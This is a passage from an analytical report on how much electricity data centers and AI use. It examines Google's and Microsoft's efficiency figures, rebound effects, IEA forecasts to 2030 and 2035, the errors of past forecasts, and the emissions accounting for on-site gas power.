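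To keep its electricity use flat in 2025 while doing that much more computing, Google would have had to nearly double its computing per kWh in one year. The best new chips improve that much on their predecessors, but a whole fleet cannot improve that much in a year unless its owner replaces almost every machine at once.

### Tokens and prompts

Direct counts of AI output show faster growth. In May 2025 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that the company's products and developer services were processing 480 trillion tokens a month, about 50 times the 9.7 trillion of a year earlier. By October 2025 Google put the monthly figure at 1.3 quadrillion.

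The energy used by a median Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold over almost exactly the same year as the 50-fold increase in tokens. It is close to meaningless to divide 50 by 33 and conclude that the electricity used for all these tokens rose by about half.

The number of tokens per prompt varies, and Google publishes neither the average nor how it has changed. If the average prompt and its answer became twice as long, perhaps because the model reasoned before replying, energy per token fell 66-fold and total electricity used for tokens fell by a quarter. If they became shorter, total electricity used for tokens rose by more than half.

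The two figures also cover different services. The token count includes everything from search summaries to software that developers build on Google's models, while the energy figure covers text prompts in the Gemini app. A developer who sends a model a 50-page document and asks for a one-word answer adds tens of thousands of tokens to the count but uses comparatively little energy. The energy figure is also a median, not a mean.

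A rough calculation in absolute terms is more informative. Suppose that every 1,000 tokens, about the size of a typical chat prompt with its context, used as much energy as one median prompt:

| | Spring 2024 | Spring 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per month | 9.7 trillion | 480 trillion | 1.3 quadrillion |
| Energy per 1,000 tokens | 7.91 Wh | 0.24 Wh | 0.24 Wh (assumed unchanged) |
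| Electricity at that rate for a year | 0.9 TWh | 1.4 TWh | 3.7 TWh |

Google's data centers used 11.8 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, according to New Project Media. On these assumptions, the growth in tokens explains only a small part of that increase. Training, images, video and ordinary services could account for the rest, as could a mean energy per prompt several times the median. At five times the median, the October rate would come to about 19 TWh a year, nearly half of Google's total electricity use in 2025. Until Google publishes a mean, the token count is very weak evidence of whether efficiency kept pace.

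### Electricity per dollar of revenue

Revenue is the easiest unit to check, because companies report it every quarter and have it audited. By this measure, cloud companies have become less efficient. Microsoft's *Data Fact Sheet* (2026) gives 75 megawatt-hours (MWh) per million dollars of revenue in fiscal 2020 and 131 in fiscal 2025. Alphabet does not publish this ratio, but readers can calculate its revenue from the emissions per dollar that it does publish.

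| MWh per million dollars of revenue | Microsoft (fiscal years) | Alphabet (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 75 | 83 |
| 2021 | 81 | 71 |
| 2022 | 92 | 77 |
| 2023 | 111 | 82 |
| 2024 | 122 | 92 |
| 2025 | 131 | |

Microsoft's revenue almost doubled in five years, from $143 billion to $282 billion, while its electricity use grew 3.4-fold. US consumer prices rose by more than 20% over the period, so electricity use per inflation-adjusted dollar of revenue roughly doubled.

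The ratio of electricity use to revenue rose most sharply in fiscal 2023, when Microsoft's revenue grew by 7% and its electricity use by 30%. Data centers have to run before customers can pay for them, so some of the increase may reflect capacity that Microsoft built ahead of sales. But the ratio kept rising for two more years. In fiscal 2025, each additional million dollars of revenue came with 197 MWh of additional electricity use, about 1.5 times the average.

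Alphabet's ratio rose by 11% from 2020 to 2024, compared with 62% at Microsoft. The smaller increase doesn't mean that Google runs better data centers, because Alphabet's revenue jumped by 41% in 2021 and most of its income comes from advertising, whose price has little to do with the computing behind it. Measured from 2021, Alphabet's ratio rose by 29%.

### Why the units disagree

| Unit of output | Growth in output | Change in output per kWh | Electricity |
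|---|---|---|---|
| Google's own measure of computing, 2019 to 2024 | 15.5 times | 6 times | 2.6 times |
| Tokens, at the energy of a median prompt, 2024 to 2025 | 50 times | 33 times | 1.5 times, for tokens only |
| Microsoft's revenue, fiscal 2020 to 2025 | 2 times | down 43% | 3.4 times |

Someone who reads only the third column could conclude that the industry's efficiency has improved enormously or that it has collapsed. Chips do more arithmetic per kWh each year, better software gets more answers out of that arithmetic, and the price of each answer is falling.

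If Microsoft's computing per kWh rose fourfold over the five years, the company did nearly 14 times as much computing for twice the revenue, or about seven times as much per dollar of sales. Some of that extra computing gave customers lower prices and better products, and some went to training models that may earn money later. The fall in revenue per kWh therefore shows that electricity use is growing faster than sales, not that engineers failed to make computing more efficient. Revenue is also a crude measure of what people get from the electricity, because it misses any benefit they don't pay for, such as free searches.

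### Google's claim of a footprint five times larger

Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) estimates that better hardware, better software and clean power avoided more than 58 million tons of emissions in 2025 across the company's operations and supply chain. Brandt writes that Google's footprint would otherwise have been five times larger. This matches Google's preferred total for 2025 of 14.5 million tons, since adding 58 million gives 72.5 million, which is five times as much.

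The estimate depends on a hypothetical Google that did all of the real company's 2025 computing but bought no clean power and made none of the efficiency improvements counted in the estimate. Trellis reports that these are improvements made since 2018.

Clean power probably accounts for around a fifth of the 58 million tons. Google's location-based and market-based emissions differed by 12.3 million tons in 2025, nearly all because of clean-power purchases. If efficiency accounts for the other 46 million tons, and if the extra electricity came from the same grids, the imagined Google would have used about 130 TWh more, or four times as much as the real one. The true multiple must be lower, since some of the 46 million tons are supply-chain emissions.

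That is less than a complete freeze in efficiency would give. At one sixth of the efficiency, Google's 2025 computing would take an extra 218 TWh and emit about 76 million more tons, not counting the extra servers. Google must therefore either leave out some of the efficiency gain or assume cleaner electricity for the imagined company.

The comparison has three problems, even if the arithmetic is sound. First, nobody could have stayed at 2018 efficiency. Chip makers stopped selling 2018 chips long ago, and any company that bought servers in 2025 got most of the improvement, whatever its climate goals. In a footnote, Brandt acknowledges counting actions taken "as part of normal operations" along with those taken for climate reasons. Comparing Google's servers with an average cloud company's would show Google's own contribution, which would be much smaller.

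Google also estimates each initiative's savings separately and then adds the results, which can understate or overstate the total when the savings compound. Suppose better chips and better software each halve the electricity a job uses, together cutting it from 40 kWh to 10. The true saving is 30 kWh. Removing one improvement at a time from today's job gives a saving of 10 kWh for each, or 20 in total. Adding one at a time to the old job gives 20 kWh for each, or 40 in total, which is as much electricity as the job originally used. Google doesn't explain in its published summary how it deals with this. Ernst & Young did not check it, because avoided emissions are not among the figures the firm reviewed.

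The most serious problem is the assumption that Google would have done the same amount of computing without the efficiency gains. Today's AI services would have cost several times as much to run, so Google would have offered fewer or smaller ones. If this rebound effect is large enough, the 46 million tons could shrink to almost nothing.

### How efficiency can raise electricity use

Rebound, the share of an expected saving that extra use cancels, can be written as a formula:

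Rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

Above 100%, electricity use ends up higher than it would have been without the improvement, which economists call backfire.

The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose that the price of computing falls in proportion to the electricity it needs, and that elasticity stays constant. If computing per kWh grows by a factor *g* and the elasticity is *ε*, then the price falls to 1/*g* of its old level and people buy *g*^*ε* times as much computing. Dividing by the efficiency gain gives the change in electricity:

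Electricity = *g*^*ε* ÷ *g* = *g*^(*ε* − 1)

Electricity use falls when *ε* is below 1, because the exponent is negative, and rises when *ε* is above 1. The table shows the effect of doubling efficiency.

| Elasticity | Computing | Electricity | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | −50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% | 41% |
| 1 | +100% | unchanged | 100% |
| 1.5 | +183% | +41% | 183% |

At an elasticity of 1, Google would have used as much electricity without efficiency gains as it did with them, but done far less computing. The gains would therefore have avoided no emissions from electricity.

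The formula assumes that price falls in step with electricity use, which is often false for AI because electricity is a small part of the cost. Take a hypothetical AI server that costs $60,000 a year to own and uses 50,000 kWh a year, which costs $4,000 at 8 cents per kWh. A new model needs half the electricity for the same work but costs the same to buy. The total cost falls from $64,000 to $62,000, about 3%. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy only 5% more computing, so electricity use falls by 48%, close to the 50% it would fall with no rebound.

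Now suppose the improvement comes from software that lets one server do the work of two. This halves the cost of the machine as well as the electricity, so the price falls by half and the bottom row of the table applies. Most of the recent gains in AI come from software like this or from chips that do more work per dollar as well as per kWh. Better cooling mostly saves only electricity. The gains that cut the price of AI most are therefore also the most likely to increase total electricity use.

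### Jevons and the evidence on AI

The idea goes back at least to *The Coal Question* (1865), in which the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines and furnaces would increase Britain's use of coal. In his best example, Scottish ironmakers cut the coal they needed for each ton of iron to less than a third of the earlier amount, yet their total coal use rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863. By the identity used here, iron output must have grown more than 30-fold. People found new uses for the cheaper iron, such as railways, which in turn made coal and iron cheaper to transport.

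In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) apply this argument to AI and dispute the common assumption that more efficient models and chips will reduce its total impact. When AI gets cheaper, people use it more, companies put it into more products, and people may change what they buy and do elsewhere. They conclude that researchers need to study these social and economic responses along with the technology. They offer a conceptual argument that a large rebound is plausible, but they don't measure one.

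Evidence from other uses of energy suggests smaller rebound effects. In a 2007 review for the UK Energy Research Centre, Steve Sorrell found that direct rebound for household heating and driving in rich countries was probably below 30%. But demand for heating and driving is limited by how warm people want their homes and how many hours they have to drive. Demand for computing has no such obvious limit, particularly when software agents can generate requests themselves.

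Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct estimate for AI in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They used data on purchases of language models through Microsoft's cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, to estimate short-run elasticities just above 1, which they interpreted as limited scope for a Jevons effect. At an elasticity of 1.1, doubling efficiency would raise electricity use by 7% if prices fell in proportion. This is far less than Jevons's tenfold increase, but efficiency gains still would not reduce electricity use. The long-run elasticity would be higher if it included new products that people build because AI has become cheap. But some customers who respond to a price cut are only switching from another model, which adds nothing to total use.

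Google's growth implies an elasticity of about 1.5 if falling costs caused all of it (15.5 is roughly 6 to the power of 1.53). The same calculation for the world's data centers from 2010 to 2018 gives 1.03. Both numbers are best read as upper limits on elasticity, because computing would have grown even if its price had stayed the same. The increase from 1.03 to about 1.5 suggests that something besides price changed.

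### The case for investment and new capabilities

The main explanation proposed for the data center boom is that AI became able to do things people wanted, such as writing software and answering hard questions. On this view, companies are building data centers because of these new abilities and because each fears falling behind its rivals. Efficiency gains are welcome but didn't start the boom.

The timing supports this. Efficiency also rose quickly in the 2010s, without any surge in electricity use. Google's electricity growth was slowing until 2023 and accelerated only as the company put generative AI into its main products. Many people have also moved to agents, which use hundreds of times as much electricity per task and cost far more. If low prices were the main attraction, they would mostly be sending more of the same cheap prompts.

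Still, those agents would be rare at the old prices. If the energy for an agent's task fell as fast as Google reports for a median prompt, the same task would have taken 33 times as much electricity a year earlier, with a similar difference in machine time. New capabilities created the demand, and efficiency determined how much of it companies could afford to meet. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued something similar in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that was unusually cheap to run. He cited Jevons and predicted that AI use would skyrocket.

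The disagreement matters less for electricity use than it seems to. Suppose a company budgets $1 billion for training compute, for reasons unrelated to efficiency. If new chips do twice as much computing per dollar and per kWh, the company trains with twice as much computing and uses the same amount of electricity. The rebound is 100%, even though investors set the budget. Efficiency would reduce electricity use only if the company planned to train a specific model and stopped when it was finished. So far, AI developers have tended to use the gain to train larger models or to train for longer.

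The two views differ on what would happen if efficiency stopped improving. If lower prices drive demand, electricity use would grow more slowly. If budgets drive demand, electricity use would keep growing with spending, and customers would get less for their money.

### When power supply is the limit

Many companies now say they cannot get electricity fast enough. Brandt complains of long waits for grid connections, and S&P Global describes the large cloud companies as scrambling to secure as much energy as possible. Some people conclude that efficiency gains cannot save electricity under these conditions, because companies will use every kWh those gains free.

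The argument is strong for a single site. Suppose a data center uses all of its 100 MW connection and has a PUE of 1.14, so about 87.7 MW reaches the computing equipment. Better cooling lowers the PUE to 1.10, which leaves 90.9 MW for the equipment. The owner installs more servers and does 3.6% more computing, while the site still draws 100 MW.

The owner has a strong reason to use the spare power. Microsoft's revenue in fiscal 2025 was about $7,600 for every MWh it used, and a MWh costs around $80 at 8 cents per kWh. The revenue figure overstates what extra computing would earn because it includes software licenses and games, but a company with customers waiting still would not leave power unused to save $80 per MWh.

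Google says that with the method AlphaEvolve found for assigning jobs to its servers, "more tasks can be completed on the same computational footprint". It does not claim that its data centers draw less power as a result.

The argument is weaker for a whole company over several years. Google's electricity use rose by 37% in 2025, so its supply was not fixed, although shortages slowed its growth. When supply can grow, efficiency could save electricity by making a future data center unnecessary. For example, a company that has 100 MW but needs 200 MW at today's efficiency could double its efficiency and cancel a planned second site. Whether it would do so depends on the same elasticity as before. If the lower price leads customers to want more computing than the first site can run, the company builds the second site anyway.

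A grid connection also limits peak power rather than yearly electricity use. In Guidi and colleagues' central case, US hyperscale sites average 58% of capacity. Software that moves AI jobs into quiet hours could raise that to 70%, so a site would use 21% more electricity through the same connection. The company would need fewer sites for the same computing, but as long as it has more work than its power supply can support, it will fill the quiet hours and build the new sites too.

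## Forecasts to 2030 and how earlier forecasts turned out

The IEA expects the world's data centers to use about 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, roughly double the 485 TWh they used in 2025. It expects AI-focused sites to account for two thirds of the increase, as their use triples to about 465 TWh. Three earlier forecasts that extended five or six years past their latest data were off by 30 to 45%, with one too high and two too low.

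The IEA expects growth in total use to slow from 17% in 2025 to an average of 14% a year from then to 2030, and growth at AI-focused sites to slow from 50% to about 25% a year. If total use kept growing by 17% a year, it would reach about 1,060 TWh in 2030, more than in any of the IEA's cases.

### The IEA's four cases

The full version of the report that Kauf presented in June 2026 gives these figures in TWh:

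| Case | Main assumption | All sites, 2030 | Hyperscale sites, 2030 | All sites, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Current trends in AI, investment and supply | 945 | 378 | 1,193 |
| Lift-Off | People adopt AI faster, and shortages ease | 1,008 | 404 | 1,637 |
| High Efficiency | Same demand as Base, more efficient technology | 868 | 390 | 1,013 |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, less investment, local delays | 833 | 275 | 942 |

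With better efficiency, data centers use only 8% less electricity in 2030 than in the Base Case, and hyperscale sites use slightly more. The whole saving comes from companies' own data centers, which use 107 TWh instead of 213. This is probably because companies move work from inefficient server rooms to the cloud, as they did in the 2010s. That lowers the world's total electricity use but raises the cloud companies' use.

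The range for 2030 is surprisingly narrow, from 12% below the Base Case to 7% above it. Kamiya and Coroamă's range for 2023 was proportionally wider, even though that year was already over.

The range for 2035 has also narrowed. In April 2025 the IEA's range was about 700 to more than 1,700 TWh. The high end has hardly changed since then, but the low end, the Headwinds case, is now a third higher, even though the agency describes that case as largely unchanged. The IEA calls all its 2035 figures exploratory. Evans (2026), in *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification*, reports that the main scenarios in the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, which cover the whole energy system, changed little from the previous year.

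Berkeley Lab's 2024 report projected that US data centers would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. From Smith and colleagues' estimate of 234 TWh for 2025, use would have to grow by 12% a year to reach the bottom of that range and 35% a year to reach the top. If growth stayed at its 2025 rate of 22%, use would reach about 425 TWh in 2028, a little below the middle of the range. The IEA's projection for the country, from 224 TWh in 2025 to 426 TWh in 2030, implies about 330 TWh in 2028.

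### What moves the result most

**Chip supply.** The IEA's model starts from market analysts' forecasts of server shipments. In the Base Case, yearly accelerator shipments grow 2.2-fold from 2025 to 2030, but electricity use at AI-focused sites grows more because new servers add to those already running. For example, if chip makers ship 100,000 AI servers in 2025 after doubling shipments every year, and each server lasts five years, about 194,000 are in use that year. If shipments then stay at 100,000 a year, 500,000 are in use by 2030, or 2.6 times as many. Much of the expected growth in electricity use therefore requires no increase in chip production, as long as operators can find power for the servers.

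In the Base Case, data centers add about 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030. If those servers ran like the hypothetical fleet used earlier to test Smith and colleagues' assumptions, each year's batch would use about 106 TWh a year, more than the gap between the Base and Lift-Off cases. The main limit on adding servers now is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts. Analysts estimate that current production can support at most 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027, and a new memory factory takes about two years to start up.

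In many places, data centers can wait five to ten years for a grid connection, and transformers take two to three years to arrive. Connection requests are a poor guide to future demand. In Texas, where record peak demand is 85 GW, large projects waiting for a connection grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, and developers will never build many of them.

The effect of higher utilization on electricity use depends on what limits growth. If chips are scarce, keeping them busier raises electricity use. In the same hypothetical fleet, raising inference servers from 20% to 40% utilization increased total electricity use by a fifth. The same percentage increase at AI-focused sites in 2030 would be more than 90 TWh. But if the amount of work is fixed, operators can do it with fewer chips and less electricity.

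**Efficiency.** The IEA expects the average PUE to fall from 1.38 to 1.29 by 2030. Without that improvement, the same computing equipment would need about 65 TWh more. Chips matter more, since the performance per watt of leading AI chips has risen by 30 to 40% a year over the past decade. If computing per kWh at AI-focused sites keeps rising that fast while their electricity use triples, they will do 11 to 16 times as much computing in 2030 as in 2025. More efficient software changes the forecast only if it leads companies to buy fewer servers, because the forecast is based on the number of servers, not the number of queries they answer.

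**The kind of AI task** people run will determine whether all those servers are needed. AI-focused sites would use about 310 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025. At 0.24 Wh each, the figure for Google's median prompt, that is enough for about 430 prompts a day for every person on Earth. At 50 Wh each, the IEA's figure for an agent that reasons, it is enough for only about two tasks per person per day. Training would take some of the electricity, and both kinds of task will probably need less energy by 2030. Even so, agents could easily use all the planned capacity, which simple chat alone could hardly fill.

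### How earlier forecasts turned out

The best-known overestimate came from Peter Huber and Mark Mills, who predicted in *Dig More Coal—the PCs Are Coming* (1999) that half of the US electric grid would power the "digital-Internet economy" within ten years. They estimated that the internet's share was already 8%. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Berkeley Lab replaced their assumptions with measured data and calculated a figure about one eighth as large. Huber and Mills had wrongly assumed, for example, that a typical personal computer and its accessories needed about 1,000 watts, several times the real figure. By 2010, data centers used only about 2% of US electricity.

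The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a more careful forecast in its 2007 report to Congress on data centers. The table compares it with three later forecasts whose outcomes are also known, or nearly so: Berkeley Lab's 2016 projection, the global study by Masanet and colleagues, and the IEA's *Electricity 2024*, published in January 2024.

| Forecast | Place and year | Forecast, TWh | Outcome, TWh | Error |
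|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, 2007 | United States, 2011 | more than 100 | about 70 | over 40% too high |
| Berkeley Lab, 2016 | United States, 2020 | 73 | about 105 (interpolated) | 30% too low |
| Masanet and colleagues, 2020 | World, 2023 | 210 | 300 to 380 | 30 to 45% too low |
| IEA, 2024 | World, 2026, with cryptocurrency | 620 to 1,050 | about 730 (partly projected) | within the range |

The claim that data centers could use more than 1,000 TWh in 2026 comes from the IEA's 2024 forecast. That figure was near the top of the forecast's range, and the central estimate was just over 800 TWh. The forecast included cryptocurrency, which the agency expected to use about 160 TWh. If data centers' electricity use grows by 17% again in 2026, it will reach about 570 TWh, or 730 TWh with that allowance for cryptocurrency, which is below the central estimate and far below 1,000 TWh.

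In *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler (2015) projected that data centers would use almost 3,000 TWh in 2030 in their central case and almost 8,000 TWh in their worst case. The IEA's Base Case for 2030 is now less than a third of that central figure.

These forecasters' errors came mostly from misjudging how fast computing would grow relative to efficiency. Those who forecast too much electricity use correctly expected demand to soar but underestimated efficiency gains. Andrae and Edler, for example, started from the growth of data traffic, but the electricity used per unit of traffic fell much faster than they assumed. Those who forecast too little extended the flat trend of the 2010s just as the easy savings from virtualization were running out and GPU servers were becoming common. Masanet and colleagues had warned that the trend might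 not last, so their 210 TWh figure was more a projection of existing trends than a prediction.

The IEA's shipment method avoids some of these problems, and growth in 2025 matched the projections the agency had published that April. One year is a weak test, because companies had already ordered most of the chips they would install that year. An error of a third would be ordinary by past standards, and it would put the 2030 total at about 630 or 1,260 TWh.

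### Emissions and on-site gas power

The IEA expects data centers' emissions to double to around 350 million tons in 2035, about 2% of the world's emissions from electricity. Electricity use in the Base Case grows by a factor of 2.46 from 2025 to 2035, so carbon per kWh must fall by about 19%:

2.46 (electricity) × 0.81 (carbon per kWh) ≈ 2 (emissions)

Most of the increase probably comes before 2030. By then the agency expects gas plants to generate about 340 TWh a year for data centers and coal plants about 200 TWh. At typical emission rates, those plants would emit roughly 340 million tons of CO2 a year.

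Some of the gas power will come from plants at the data centers. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas capacity by 2030, mostly in the United States. More than 70 GW of such capacity is in development, but only 5.6 GW was under construction in the agency's latest count.

On-site gas plants can serve less demand than their total capacity. Each turbine is out of service for 5 to 15% of the year, so a 1 GW data center that relies on its own gas plant needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines. Allowing for spares, the IEA estimates that 15 to 27 GW of on-site capacity could serve 9 to 20 GW of demand. The extra turbines also make the power expensive. Power from plants with less reliable turbines costs about $180 to $220 per MWh, while large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 per MWh for grid power. Developers choose on-site gas mainly to avoid waiting for a grid connection,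 although new turbines can take five years to arrive.

At the 70% average load that the agency assumes in its cost estimates, meeting 9 to 20 GW of demand would take 55 to 123 TWh a year. Burning gas releases about 200 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh of heat, so a turbine that turns 40% of the heat into electricity emits about 500 grams per kWh of electricity. At that rate, the plants would emit 28 to 61 million tons a year. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together report about 55 million tons of location-based emissions from all the electricity they buy.

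A company that generates its own power reports the emissions under Scope 1 instead of Scope 2. Suppose a company opens a data center that uses 1 TWh a year. It can buy grid power that emits 400 grams of CO2 per kWh and cover all of it with certificates, or run its own gas turbines, which emit 500 grams per kWh.

| Source of power | Scope 1, tons | Location-based Scope 2, tons | Market-based Scope 2, tons |
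|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, with certificates | 0 | 400,000 | 0 |
| Alder Cloud's own turbines | 500,000 | 0 | 0 |

Alder Cloud emits more with its own turbines but reports no Scope 2 emissions for the site by either method. Anyone who follows only Scope 2 would miss the site's emissions. But a company that has long reported near-zero emissions from electricity would now have a large Scope 1 figure that certificates cannot reduce.

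Reported emissions can also depend on who owns the turbines. If another company owns and runs them and sells Alder Cloud the power, the emissions are Scope 1 for the seller and Scope 2 for Alder Cloud, which may then be able to use certificates to lower its market-based total. Two companies with identical gas plants beside their data centers could therefore report very different emissions.

### Forecasting emissions from spending

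*Hyperscaler emissions expected to jump 60 percent in 2026* (Giles, 2026) reports Bricola Group's forecast for Alphabet, AWS, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Bricola is a startup founded by Jimmy Gillan, a former Amazon economist.

| Five companies' emissions, million tons | 2025 | 2026 forecast | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before certificates and similar purchases | about 137 | 215 | 57% |
| After certificates and similar purchases | 87 | 140 | 61% |

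Gillan compared each company's past capital spending with its past emissions and used the relationship to estimate emissions from new spending. Companies publish their spending in their financial results, five to nine months before their sustainability reports, so the method gives an early estimate. He used confirmed spending for Microsoft and Oracle, whose fiscal years end in mid-year, and the companies' stated spending plans for the other three.

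The method suits embodied emissions better than electricity use. A server bought in December adds its full manufacturing emissions to that year's total but uses almost no electricity until the next year.

Rising prices are a bigger problem. According to the IEA, the price of memory rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, so a dollar may now buy less hardware than it did in the years on which Gillan's model is based. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on equipment whose manufacture emits 10 million tons. The next year it spends $175 billion, but prices are 25% higher, so it gets only 40% more equipment. Emissions rise to 14 million tons, while a model based only on dollars would predict 17.5 million.

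Bricola's forecast for Alphabet looks especially high, at just over 53 million tons in 2026 before certificates. Google's reported emissions for 2025 were 31.2 million tons on the most comparable basis, so they would have to rise by about 70% in one year. A large increase is likely, since large cloud companies and their newer rivals planned to spend 75% more in 2026 than in 2025. The companies' sustainability reports in 2027 will show whether emissions rose as fast as Bricola forecast.
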